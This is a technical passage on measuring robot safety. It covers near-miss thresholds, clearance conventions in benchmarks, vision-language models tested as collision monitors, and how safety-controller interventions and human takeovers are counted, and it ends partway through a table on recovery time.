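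Counting near misses is not a reliable way to catch the error, though. The next table repeats the encounter with different starting gaps.

| Gap when the robot receives the command | Simulator | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | Stops at 0.95 m | Stops at 0.65 m |
| 1.2 m | Stops at 0.55 m | Near miss at 0.25 m |
| 0.9 m | Near miss at 0.25 m | Collision |
| 0.6 m | Collision | Collision |

Each column contains one near miss. The slower brakes turned one harmless stop into a near miss and one near miss into a collision, so the count stayed the same. The clearances show the problem, because wherever the robot stopped in time on hardware, it stopped 30 centimetres closer than in the simulator.

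### Choosing a threshold and counting events

Traffic researchers often use a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds as the threshold for a dangerous encounter, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026). For crossing paths, they often use post-encroachment time instead, with thresholds of up to 6 seconds. This is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and the other entering it. It is only known after the event, so it can't trigger a warning.

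There is no strong reason to apply car thresholds to indoor robots. One alternative is to base the threshold on what the robot can physically do. Salah and colleagues describe a measure that divides the distance to the collision point by the minimum stopping distance. When this ratio is below 1, braking alone can't prevent contact. The threshold is only as accurate as the assumed delay and braking force, which are among the things simulators get wrong.

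TouchSafeBench set its threshold at 1.5 metres for a different purpose, to collect suitable video clips. Among the other distances it tested, 0.8 metres produced too few events, and 2.0 metres produced events so long that they looked like ordinary walking side by side.

Near misses can be double-counted, just as repeated contacts can, for example when a robot follows a person at about 1.5 metres and drifts back and forth across the threshold. The designers merged approaches separated by fewer than a set number of video frames, at 30 frames per second. This table shows how many events they found with each combination.

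| Distance threshold | Merged if under 5 frames apart | Under 15 frames | Under 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 617 | 558 | 536 |
| 1.0 m | 956 | 830 | 747 |
| 1.5 m | 1,141 | 868 | 733 |
| 2.0 m | 1,015 | 812 | 728 |

With a threshold of 1.5 metres, the near-miss count is 56% higher with the shortest merging period than with the longest, even though the robot's behaviour is identical. Raising the threshold to 2.0 metres lowers the count, because separate approaches merge into longer ones. Testers can avoid most of this dependence on settings by recording the lowest clearance or TTC in each encounter and publishing the full distribution, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

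Time below a margin doesn't depend on merging, but it penalises a robot for calmly following somebody. Such a robot's time to collision (TTC) stays high because the gap is barely closing. Partly for this reason, *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulated test of robots among pedestrians, reports both TTC and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. It caps them at 10 seconds and 10 metres because larger values make no difference to safety but would raise the averages and make the robot look safer than it was.

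### What happens to failed trials

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a safety controller for a wheeled robot with one forward-facing camera. They started with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and gave it exact positions from a simulator. They then trained a neural network to make the same corrections using camera images and the robot's speed. The test covered three navigation policies in three simulated scenes, each with a moving person, with 100 trials per combination.

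Their average margin is the minimum surface-to-surface clearance in each trial, averaged over all trials. Every failed trial counts as zero, even if the robot ran out of time without touching anything. Dividing the average by the success rate therefore gives the average clearance in successful trials, shown in the last row.

| Average over nine combinations, in simulation | Policy alone | With the camera-only controller |
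|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 53% | 86% |
| Successful trials | 49% | 74% |
| Average margin, with failures as zero | 0.20 m | 0.32 m |
| Average margin in successful trials | 0.41 m | 0.43 m |

The controller clearly prevented collisions. The published margin also rose by more than half, but nearly all of that rise came from a drop in failed trials, which count as zero. In successful trials, the robot kept about the same distance as before. This comparison slightly understates the controller's benefit, since some of the extra successes were probably difficult trials with little room.

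The convention can also make a cautious robot look unsafe. In the lobby scene, one of the older safety controllers raised one policy's share of collision-free trials from 65% to 76%, but the average margin fell from 0.30 to 0.11 metres because the robot ran out of time in more than half the trials.

Yoo and colleagues then ran 180 episodes on a physical robot, with five people as moving obstacles. The robot avoided collisions in 39 of 90 episodes without the controller and in 71 of 90 with it. In one outdoor combination, the collision-free share rose from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10, while the average margin fell from 0.13 to 0.07 metres. Time-outs can't explain this fall, because the number of successes rose from three to five. The clearance in successful episodes must have dropped from about 0.43 to about 0.14 metres. The controller may have turned some collisions into very close passes, although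 five episodes are too few to be sure.

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the opposite approach and calculates clearance and TTC over successful episodes only. Failed episodes are often shorter and end abruptly, which distorts both figures. Excluding them makes the results easier to interpret, but it also removes every episode with a collision, so the clearance means little without the collision rate.

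### Can a model tell a near miss from a coming collision?

A near miss is also a good test for a program meant to raise an alarm. TouchSafeBench (May 2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. The model sees three frames from a simulated episode, without steering the robot, and chooses one of three labels: safe, contact with the surroundings, or contact with the person.

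The labels in one task describe what is happening now, and those in the other, an early-warning task, describe what is about to happen. The early-warning frames come from the last second before the robot hits its surroundings, or from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before it hits the person. Each task has 450 clips, 150 for each label. The "safe" clips include near misses, in which the robot and the person are within 1.5 metres of each other but no contact follows, so any alarm on these clips is false.

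The table gives results for colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, a measure that is averaged over the three labels and falls with both missed events and false alarms.

| | Present state | Early warning | Near misses that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 41 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 48 | 64% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 50 | 42 | 34% |
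| Human expert | 58 | 60 | 47% |

Adding two outside cameras raised the human expert's scores to 74 and 75 and cut false alarms to 22%. The best model score under any condition was 56 for the present state and 51 for early warning. These models are not yet usable as safety monitors. A model that raises the alarm at most harmless passes would stop the robot constantly, and the problem would be worse in ordinary use, where collisions are much rarer than in the test set, where they make up a third of the cases.

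Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better overall. With colour-coded depth images, it raised an alarm at only 14% of near misses, but its early-warning scores for both kinds of contact also fell because it raised fewer alarms in general, including correct ones. All the models did worst with furniture and walls, recognising contact with the surroundings in only 21% of clips on average, compared with 39% for contact with a person. In about half of their errors on imminent furniture collisions, they predicted contact with the person instead.

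The same paper repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot among people. A motion-capture system, which locates markers using fixed cameras, supplied the true distances. The recordings contain no contact, so the question was whether the robot was within a metre of a person. The model was right in 52% of present-state clips, about the same as guessing, and raised an alarm at 10 of 12 near misses. Its answers matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates were poor. In 6 of 20 frames where the robot was more than two metres away, the model put it within one metre.

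### Tracking error on a physical robot

Jafari and colleagues measured distances with the robot's own sensors. Two depth cameras tracked the pedestrian's body about ten times a second, and a laser scanner provided a separate position. Yoo and colleagues list a camera and wheel sensors for their robot but no outside tracking system, so it is unclear how accurate their physical clearances are.

Tracking errors affect a minimum distance more than an average one. Suppose a robot waits 60 centimetres from a person for three seconds and takes ten readings a second, each with a typical random error of 5 centimetres. The lowest of the 30 readings will be around 50 centimetres, so a 50-centimetre threshold would count about half of these harmless waits as near misses. Slow sampling can make the minimum distance look too large, because the closest moment can fall between two readings.

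Measurement error affects TTC more, because TTC also depends on speed. If the tracker calculates closing speed from two successive readings, each with the 5-centimetre error, the speed will typically be wrong by about 0.7 metres per second. In the braking example, where the true TTC is 0.8 seconds, the measured value could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Testers therefore smooth the data. Salah and colleagues report that most tracking systems use some version of a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones. Some also use filters that draw on later readings, which makes the record cleaner but adds a delay if the robot needs the result live. Even with smoothing, trackers tend to lose people or confuse them with each other when two parties are negotiating who goes first, and those are the moments that matter for near misses. A tracker can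 fail at those moments even if it does well on standard accuracy tests.

These measurement differences make a direct comparison between simulated and physical near misses unfair. A fairer comparison would give the simulated positions the same sampling rate, random errors and smoothing as the physical data before calculating any near-miss measures.

### Do near misses predict collisions?

Traffic researchers have spent decades studying how near misses relate to crashes, because crashes at any one junction are rare. The simplest method assumes a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) argues that it is hard to ensure this ratio is stable. In an extreme example from robotics, 73% of episodes in TouchSafeBench's simulation ended with the robot touching the person, while the real recordings contain many close approaches and no contact.

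Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, can estimate collisions without such a ratio. Songchitruksa was an early proponent of its use in road safety, in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*. The method fits a curve to the most dangerous encounters and extends it to the point of contact, where TTC reaches zero. Researchers select either the worst encounter from each block of time or every encounter beyond a threshold. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) notes that the data usually come from a few hours to a few days of video.

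With the threshold method, the chance that a near miss becomes a collision is

$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $u$ is the TTC threshold, $\sigma$ reflects how far below the threshold near misses typically fall, and $\xi$ sets how quickly more extreme events become rarer. (When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$.) Multiplying by the number of near misses gives the expected collisions during the observation period, which researchers then scale up. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this with simulated traffic to predict crashes per year.

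Suppose a delivery robot has 200 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 40 hours, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds.

| Value of $\xi$ | Predicted time between collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | About 210,000 hours |
| 0 | About 360 hours |
| 0.1 | About 54 hours |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.07, so the data could hardly distinguish a robot that hits somebody every week or two of continuous use from one that does so every 24 years. More data would help, but the prediction would still depend on the shape of the curve where there are no observations.

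In some traffic studies, such estimates agreed well with recorded crashes, although researchers disagree about which of the two sampling methods is more accurate. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) provides a weaker check. It applied the theory to sensor data from Waymo's autonomous cars and compared the predictions with observed near misses, not crashes. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. The errors at the severe end are concerning because the method has to extrapolate from severe near misses to crashes. Validating it properly for robots would require a fleet that logs both near misses and collisions over thousands of hours.

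The method also assumes that a collision is a near miss that went slightly further. This is reasonable for slow brakes, which reduce every clearance a little. It fails for glass walls, such as those the Spot nearly hit in the object-search trials by Chua and colleagues. A robot that can't detect glass records open space until the collision, so its own log contains no near misses with glass to extrapolate from. I would therefore trust near misses as a warning of gradual faults such as delay, wear and poor tuning, but much less as a forecast of the total collision rate.

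### Skilled passes and helpful pedestrians

Some tasks require a robot to pass close to objects. A robot that drives through a narrow doorway has to come within centimetres of the frame, and an arm that picks a cup from a crowded shelf has to reach between the other cups. A fixed clearance threshold would flag these passes even when the robot moves precisely. Testers can allow for this by using a smaller threshold for planned passes, or by checking whether the robot could still have stopped. Repeated runs also help distinguish skill from luck, because a skilled robot should leave nearly the same gap each time.

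People's reactions can create the opposite problem by making an unsafe robot look safe. In the braking example, if the person stops walking when the robot starts to brake, the final gap on hardware is 0.50 metres instead of 0.25. The simulator predicted 0.55 metres for a person who kept walking, so a tester would see close agreement and might never notice the extra delay.

Jafari and colleagues deliberately included this kind of cooperation. Ten participants each walked towards a robot 20 times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide, and were told to react to it as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. The robot used four steering methods, two based on distance and two on projected TTC. The TTC-based methods slowed down earlier and achieved a higher minimum TTC. This is a fair result for the robot and pedestrian together, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform without the pedestrian's cooperation.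 It is also partly circular, because the TTC-based methods steered by the same quantity the researchers used to score them.

The participants were all young men who mostly trusted robots, so clearances might be quite different for a child or someone looking at a phone. Some participants felt less comfortable with the safer methods because the robot nearly stopped just before reaching them, which they read as hesitation. To separate the robot's contribution to the clearance from the pedestrian's, testers could repeat the same encounters with a padded dummy that moves on a track and never gives way, and report both sets of clearances.

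## Safety-controller interventions: how often the robot is overruled

In the corridor example, the controller intervened once in the simulator and once on hardware, but only the physical robot hit the box. A controller intervenes when it predicts danger, so the number of interventions depends on the controller's rule and sensors as well as on the robot's policy. Two controllers that protect the same robot equally well can therefore have very different intervention counts.

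### Switching to a backup controller

In the simplest design, the policy drives until some test of the situation fails, and then a more cautious program drives until the test passes again. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of this on physical wheeled robots with a policy trained in simulation. Each robot classified its surroundings as a simple, complex or emergency situation. A conventional controller handled simple situations, the learned policy handled complex ones, and a separate safe policy handled emergencies. Only a switch to the safe policy is a safety intervention, so counting every change of controller would overstate the danger.

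The test can also be a neural network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, paired a fast policy with a recovery policy on a four-legged Unitree Go1, which reached 3.1 metres per second. A network estimates a "reach-avoid value" $V$, which is zero or below if the fast policy, continuing from the present state, would reach its target without hitting anything:

$$V(s) = \max\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{l(s),\ V(s')\}\}$$

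Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next state. $\zeta$ is positive when the robot has hit something, and $l$ is zero or negative when it has reached the target. The value is positive if the robot collides at any step before reaching the target.

When the estimate rises to a threshold just below zero, the program searches for a velocity that takes the robot towards its goal and keeps the estimate in the safe range. The recovery policy follows that velocity until the estimate for the fast policy is back in the safe range. Because the estimate applies only to the fast policy, it can trigger a switch where a better policy could have carried on. He and colleagues trained the network entirely in simulation, so its estimates would understate the danger on a floor more slippery than the simulated ones.

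### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis takes the best possible commands as its reference. Its safety value is the lowest safety margin the robot will ever reach if every future command is the safest available. Engineers calculate it by working backwards:

$$V(x) = \min\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\}$$

where $\ell$ is the present margin and $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows from state $x$ after command $u$. (Here, unlike in *Agile But Safe*, positive means safe.) A controller with this value can leave the policy alone until the last moment at which the backup still works. Engineers call such a controller "least restrictive".

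Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 metres per second towards a fixed obstacle and has to stay at least 0.3 metres away from it. If the robot can brake at 1.0 metres per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. The least restrictive controller therefore does nothing until the clearance falls to 0.8 metres, and then brakes fully.

The calculation quickly becomes too large as variables are added. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. A robot hand may have 16 joints. Engineers then either simplify the model or train a network to estimate the value, which gives up the guarantee.

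A controller that protects people also has to allow for everything a person might do next. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, built a simulated benchmark for robot arms working with people and included a shield that does this. The shield works in short cycles:

1. It turns the policy's action into an intended path for the arm.
2. It plans a stopping path that would begin after one small step along the intended path.
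3. It calculates every position that the person and the robot could occupy until the robot has stopped.
4. If the two sets don't overlap dangerously, the robot takes the small step. Otherwise it follows the last stopping path that passed the check.

The robot always has a verified way to stop if it starts in a safe state and the measurements and assumed limits on human movement are correct. Stopping would make handovers impossible, so a second mode slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. Thumm and colleagues report success and reward for the trained policies, but not how often the shield intervened. A policy that succeeds through careful planning could therefore score the same as one that the shield repeatedly stops.

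### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, the formula that Yoo and colleagues used to train their camera-only controller, steps in earlier and more gently. It lets the safety margin $h$ shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The controller then chooses the command closest to the policy's that satisfies this condition. A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot approach faster.

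For the same robot with $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a clearance of 1.0 metre leaves a margin of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 metres, so the highest allowed speed is 0.7 metres per second. The policy commands 1.0 metre per second, and the controller cuts this by 0.3 metres per second. The allowed speed keeps falling as the robot approaches the obstacle, and the robot settles 0.3 metres from it.

At this clearance of 1.0 metre, the barrier function has already intervened, while the least restrictive controller has not. Both keep the robot 0.3 metres away, and neither needs more braking than is available. A difference in their intervention counts would therefore reflect the controllers' designs rather than the robot's safety.

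### When the sensor reads too far

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 0.2 metres too far. At a true clearance of 1.0 metre, the controller receives 1.2, calculates a margin of 0.9 and cuts only 0.1 metres per second from the command. The robot is in more danger than it would be with an accurate sensor, because it is travelling faster at the same distance, but the recorded intervention is only a third as large.

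| True clearance | Cut with an accurate sensor | Cut with a sensor that reads 0.2 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.1 m/s | None |
| 1.0 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 1.0 m/s (robot stops) | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.1 m | Robot never gets this close | 1.0 m/s (robot stops) |

With an error of more than 0.3 metres, the robot would touch the obstacle before the controller stopped it. Even the smaller error can prevent an intervention. If the policy turns the robot away on its own at a true clearance of 1.15 metres, only the controller with the accurate sensor records an intervention.

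In a simulator, the tester can introduce such an error deliberately. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simple simulations of a cart that balances a pole and of drones that move in one or two dimensions. The tester writes the safety rules as formulas and can add noise, a lasting step or a brief impulse to the commands or measurements, change the masses, or push the robot. A lasting step in a measured position works like the 0.2-metre error. The disturbances are repeatable, so testers can apply the same ones to every controller.

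*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options may make safe-control-gym more suitable for sim-to-real research than Safety Gym, the earlier OpenAI benchmark. But Yuan and colleagues worked only in simulation, and the size of the error to add must be measured on a physical robot.

### Learned corrections

Some controllers have no explicit model of danger. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a network to correct the commands of a finished policy for a robot hand. The network receives the policy's command and outputs a correction $\delta$, which the program adds to that command. During training in simulation, each step with the object still in the hand earns

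$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of joints, here 16, and $w$ sets the price of correcting. An uncorrected step earns 1. With $w$ at 0.5, changing every joint's command by half its limit still earns 0.89. Dropping the object ends the episode and all further reward, so the network learns to make modest corrections that keep the object in the hand.

The training program varied $w$ between 0 and 2 and gave its value to the network, so an operator can adjust how cautious the finished controller is. On a simulated rubber duck, the policy alone dropped the object in 9.1% of goals and reached 92.1% of them. With $w$ at 0.5, it dropped 4.5% and reached 91.3%. With $w$ at 0, which means no penalty for corrections, drops fell to 2.5% but the hand reached only 70.4% of its goals.

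This kind of controller changes nearly every command slightly, so its interventions need to be measured by size rather than by frequency.

### Four ways to count

**Share of steps changed** is the fraction of control steps in which the controller altered the command. It depends on what counts as a step. In Human-Robot Gym, the shield runs 25 checks for each action of the policy. If it overrides the command at one check per action, the share is 4% when each check counts as a step and 100% when each action does.

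**Size of change** is the difference between the policy's command and the one the robot executed. Chuang and colleagues report its root mean square, the square root of the average squared change, as a percentage of the largest allowed command. Constant small corrections and rare large ones can produce the same score. A controller scores 10% if it changes every command by 10% of that maximum, or if it changes one command in a hundred by 100% of it and leaves the rest unchanged.

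**Events per hour** counts separate interventions. Suppose a robot runs for ten minutes at ten steps per second, and the controller changes 300 of its 6,000 steps. That could be one 30-second intervention in front of a box, or 60 half-second corrections in a crowded corridor. The share of steps changed is 5% in both cases, but the first run has 6 events per hour and the second has 360.

**Human takeovers per hour or kilometre** measures how often a person took control. It depends on the person's judgement and includes takeovers for dangers that the safety controller missed.

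Counting events requires a rule for merging steps, for the same reason that near misses do. A controller near its threshold often flickers, taking control for one step and returning it for the next few. A workable rule is:

1. Mark a step as changed if the executed command differs from the policy's by more than 5% of the command's range.
2. Start an event at the first changed step.
3. End the event when the controller has left the commands alone for one full second.
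4. Record the event's duration, its largest change and the lowest clearance during it.

If the controller changes the robot's action at every fifth step for three seconds, at ten steps per second, this rule counts one event instead of six. The one-second gap should be longer than the delays in the robot's sensors and motors, or a single encounter will split into several events. It should also be shorter than the usual time between obstacles, or separate encounters will merge. Testers can show how much the choice matters by repeating the count with gaps of half a second and two seconds.

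### A shield with its own sensor

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports the share of steps in which the safety controller changed the robot's action, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Two networks control the robot. A large one summarises the images and the written instruction as a short list of numbers. A very small one, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from that summary and a few safety readings.

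The small network is simple enough to verify mathematically. Before the robot runs, a verification program divides all possible inputs into regions and looks for those in which the network obeys the safety rules. For indoor navigation, the rules forbid driving forward when an obstacle is within 20 centimetres ahead, or turning towards one that close on either side. A region is certified only if the rules hold for any summary the large network supplies, so certification doesn't depend on that network reading the image or instruction correctly. The certificate is statistical, and in the simulated tests it allowed up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe. While the robot runs, the shield checks actions only outside the certified regions and replaces those that break a rule.

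| Simulated task | Success, without → with shield | Episodes with a violation, without → with | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom network | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

A shield can reduce task success even when it changes few steps. For SmolVLA, it changed about one step in 90, yet success fell by 12 percentage points. Only 2.7% of the unshielded episodes contained a violation, so most of the lost successes must have been in episodes that would have been safe without the shield. The policy probably got stuck repeating a forbidden command, though this can't be confirmed from the published totals. In the simple arena, the shield changed some steps even though the policy had no violations without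 it, because the rules forbid moving towards a boundary well before the robot reaches it.

Corsi and colleagues report results over 18 episodes of a physical test in which a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2 navigated to areas marked on the floor. With the shield, the robot had no collisions, while 27.8% of episodes without it included a collision, which matches 5 out of 18. The success rate was 61.1%, or 11 out of 18, in both conditions. The shield therefore seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures without changing the number of successes. With only 18 episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be substantial.

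The shield changed 7.8% of steps on hardware, about seven times the highest simulated figure. The reality gap may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The physical policy had no overhead view of the arena, which measured about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, compared with 6 by 6 metres in the simulated indoor task. A robot in such a small space is near a wall much more of the time.

Corsi and colleagues describe the 7.8% as consistent with verification, which left 22.9% of possible inputs uncertified. This is a weak check because verification weights all combinations of sensor readings equally, while a real robot encounters some constantly and others never. SmolVLA's network had a larger certified volume than the other indoor network (91.2% compared with 78.9%), but its shield changed nine times as many steps.

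A major strength of the shield in this test was that it had its own source of information. The policy got the robot's position from an external tracker, while the shield used distances from a laser scanner on the robot. On one occasion the tracker gave a badly wrong position, and the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles.

Another weakness is that the laser data can miss obstacles. The program reduces each scan to eleven distances across the front half-circle. If a direction returns no valid reading, the program enters 3 metres, the largest value, so a pane of glass or a very dark surface can register as free space. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring directions are about 6 centimetres apart, so a thin chair leg can fit between them.

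The program also averages three to five scans, taken at about ten a second, to remove noise. Averaging five scans delays the distance reading by 0.2 seconds. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, a wall ahead then seems 5 centimetres farther away than it is, which is a quarter of the 20-centimetre threshold. All of these errors would reduce the number of interventions.

### Fewer drops, at a cost in goals

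The main physical test by Chuang and colleagues was far longer, with 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours of scheduled handling. A robot hand with 16 joints had to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass to one position after another without dropping it. One version of the policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and another had only a depth camera on the wrist. Each version ran with and without the learned safety controller.

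Each of these four conditions had 24 runs of 50 goals, at 10 seconds per goal, or 3.33 hours in total. The rates in this table are the number of drops in each condition divided by 3.33 hours.

| | Motion capture, policy alone | Motion capture, with controller | Camera, policy alone | Camera, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Drops per hour | 4.8 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 13.8 |
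| Goals reached | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Average time to first drop | 334 s | 465 s | 228 s | 354 s |

The hourly rates are slightly too low because a drop ended the attempt before its 10 seconds were over. The average times count a run with no drop as 500 seconds, its full length, so they understate how long the safest configurations would last.

With motion capture, the controller prevented 12 drops, but the robot reached 44 fewer goals, or nearly four fewer per drop prevented. With the camera, it prevented 42 drops and the robot reached 62 fewer goals, about one and a half per drop. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the object, since missing four goals to prevent one drop is easier to justify for a wineglass than for a rubber toy.

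The goals in the table allowed errors of 2 centimetres and 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). Success dropped more when the work had to be more precise. At half those tolerances, success with motion capture fell from 75.6% to 67.2%.

The controller could also make the hand too passive, because it isn't given the goal or rewarded for reaching it. In a separate test, the hand had to keep an object turning while the arm swung about. The hand held on to the object in 38 of 40 trials with the controller, compared with 32 without it. But in 3 of the 10 controlled trials at the harder lightbulb position, the fingers barely moved and the bulb stopped turning. These trials would count as complete successes if only drops were recorded.

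### Where the real camera did worse than the simulated one

Most of the remaining drops with the camera involved the wineglass. The controller reduced wineglass drops only from 51 to 40, while it reduced drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6. To find out why, Chuang and colleagues replayed recorded camera images through the policy's network, which estimates the object's position and orientation as a by-product, and compared the estimates with motion capture.

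The typical error for the lightbulb and the duck was about the same as in simulation, but errors for the knife and the wineglass were often much larger. The estimated orientation was wrong by more than 45 degrees in 22% of the real steps for the knife, compared with 5% in simulation, and in 21% for the wineglass, compared with 0.1%. The median position error for the wineglass rose from 10 to 16.5 millimetres.

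This resembles the case of the faulty distance sensor because the controller uses the same camera as the policy. An error that causes the policy to make a bad movement can also keep the controller from detecting the danger. The sizes of the corrections are consistent with this explanation.

| Object | Average correction, motion capture | Average correction, camera | Drops with controller, motion capture | Drops with controller, camera |
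|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 8.5% | 7.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 15.4% | 13.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Knife | 9.3% | 6.6% | 1 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 8.9% | 6.6% | 1 | 40 |

For the wineglass, the camera-based controller made smaller corrections than the motion-capture one but had 40 times as many drops. Smaller corrections therefore do not necessarily mean that a system needed less help.

The corrections were also 13–15% smaller for the two objects that the camera tracked well, so poor sensing probably isn't the only reason for the drop. The larger drop of 26–29% for the knife and the wineglass fits the explanation that poor sensing contributed, but four objects are too few to establish it. The two versions also used different networks for both the policy and the controller.

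Some drops were hard to foresee even with good sensing. Chuang and colleagues observed objects slipping out of apparently stable grasps after barely visible finger movements. They suggest this may be why constant small corrections worked better than controllers that intervene only when they predict a failure. In simulation, they compared the learned corrections with two controllers that use a learned reachability value. One switches fully to a backup action, and the other uses the value as a barrier function to find the smallest sufficient change.

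| Controller (simulated rubber duck) | Average correction | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Learned corrections | 15.3% | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Reachability value as a barrier | 17.2% | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Switch to backup, cautious setting | 16.5% | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Switch to backup, relaxed setting | 2.9% | 90.8% | 9.4% |

Three of the controllers changed the commands by similar amounts, but one prevented about half of the drops and another hardly any. At its relaxed setting, the switching controller still altered the robot's behaviour without preventing any drops. Testers can't tell from an intervention count whether the interventions helped, so they also need to run the robot with the controller off for comparison, on the same sequence of tasks where possible, as Chuang and colleagues did.

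### Human takeovers

A person watching the robot also acts as a safety controller, with better general knowledge but slower reactions than an automatic one. In the trials by Chua and colleagues, the observer made two emergency stops at a glass wall, or about three takeovers per 100 trials. An automatic controller whose sensor couldn't detect glass would have recorded no interventions there.

Takeovers also happen for reasons unrelated to danger. In the tests by Chuang and colleagues, for example, someone reset the robot hand whenever the object was stuck in one place for two goals in a row. Testers should record the reason for each takeover and whether the automatic controller had already intervened, and report safety takeovers separately.

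The best-known takeover figures come from self-driving cars. In the mid-2010s, California began requiring companies testing them on its public roads to report "disengagements", times when the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The distance driven per disengagement is a poor basis for ranking companies.

The companies chose their own roads, and a kilometre on an empty highway is less risky than one in a city centre. Whether safety required a takeover was partly a matter of judgement. A company can also improve its ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which makes testing more dangerous. A company that moves its cars to harder streets because the cars have improved may report more disengagements than before.

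The same problems apply to a delivery robot with a remote operator. If one operator supervises ten robots instead of one, takeovers per robot may fall simply because the operator notices fewer problems.

### What a low intervention rate can mean

A low intervention rate may mean that the policy rarely does anything dangerous, that the controller fails to detect the danger, or that the route contains little danger. Each explanation requires a different response. The intervention log alone isn't enough to tell which one is right, but adding three other measurements usually is.

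| Reason for the low rate | Encounters with obstacles per hour | Lowest clearance, measured by an outside tracker | Controller's response to a deliberate approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | Many | Comfortable | On time |
| Blind controller | Many | Small | Late or absent |
| Easy route | Few | Comfortable | On time |

An outside tracker has to measure the clearance because the controller's own sensor would repeat its error. If that sensor reads 0.2 metres too far, the log records a stop at the required 0.3 metres when the robot is actually 0.1 metres away.

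In the deliberate approach, the tester replaces the policy with a script that drives the robot straight at a soft obstacle. Every run then requires an intervention, so any failure to intervene comes from the safety controller and not the policy. The obstacles should include ones that sensors tend to miss, such as clear plastic, black cloth and thin poles.

The tester can also recalculate the interventions after an ordinary run by using a program to apply the controller's rule to the tracker's distances. This gives what the controller would have done with perfect sensing at each recorded moment. In the barrier-function example, the logged cut would be 0.1 metres per second at a clearance of 1.0 metre, and the recalculated cut would be 0.3 metres per second. The comparison isolates the sensor's effect without a second run, although it can't show where the robot would have gone after the larger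 cut.

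## Recovery times after a disturbance

A safety controller's log ends when the controller hands control back to the policy, but the robot may still be off its route, off balance or lying on the floor. Few benchmarks report how long the robot then takes to recover, and tests of walking robots often record only whether the robot fell.

### Defining the end of a recovery

The tester first chooses an error $e(t)$, such as how far the robot's body leans from upright or how far it is from its route. Recovery time is the first moment after the disturbance at which the error enters a tolerance band and stays there for a set period:

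$$T = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : |e(s)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \in [t,\ t+h]\,\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the edge of the band, $h$ is the hold period, and $t=0$ is the end of the disturbance. The hold period is necessary because a robot that rocks back and forth is upright for an instant on every swing.

Take a walking robot that is leaning at 10 degrees after a push lasting 0.2 seconds. It rocks about once a second, and its swings get smaller, so its lean $t$ seconds after the push is

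$$\theta(t) = 10^\circ\, e^{-t} \cos(2\pi t)$$

The recovery time depends on the band and the hold period.

| Tolerance band | Held for 0.2 s | Held for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
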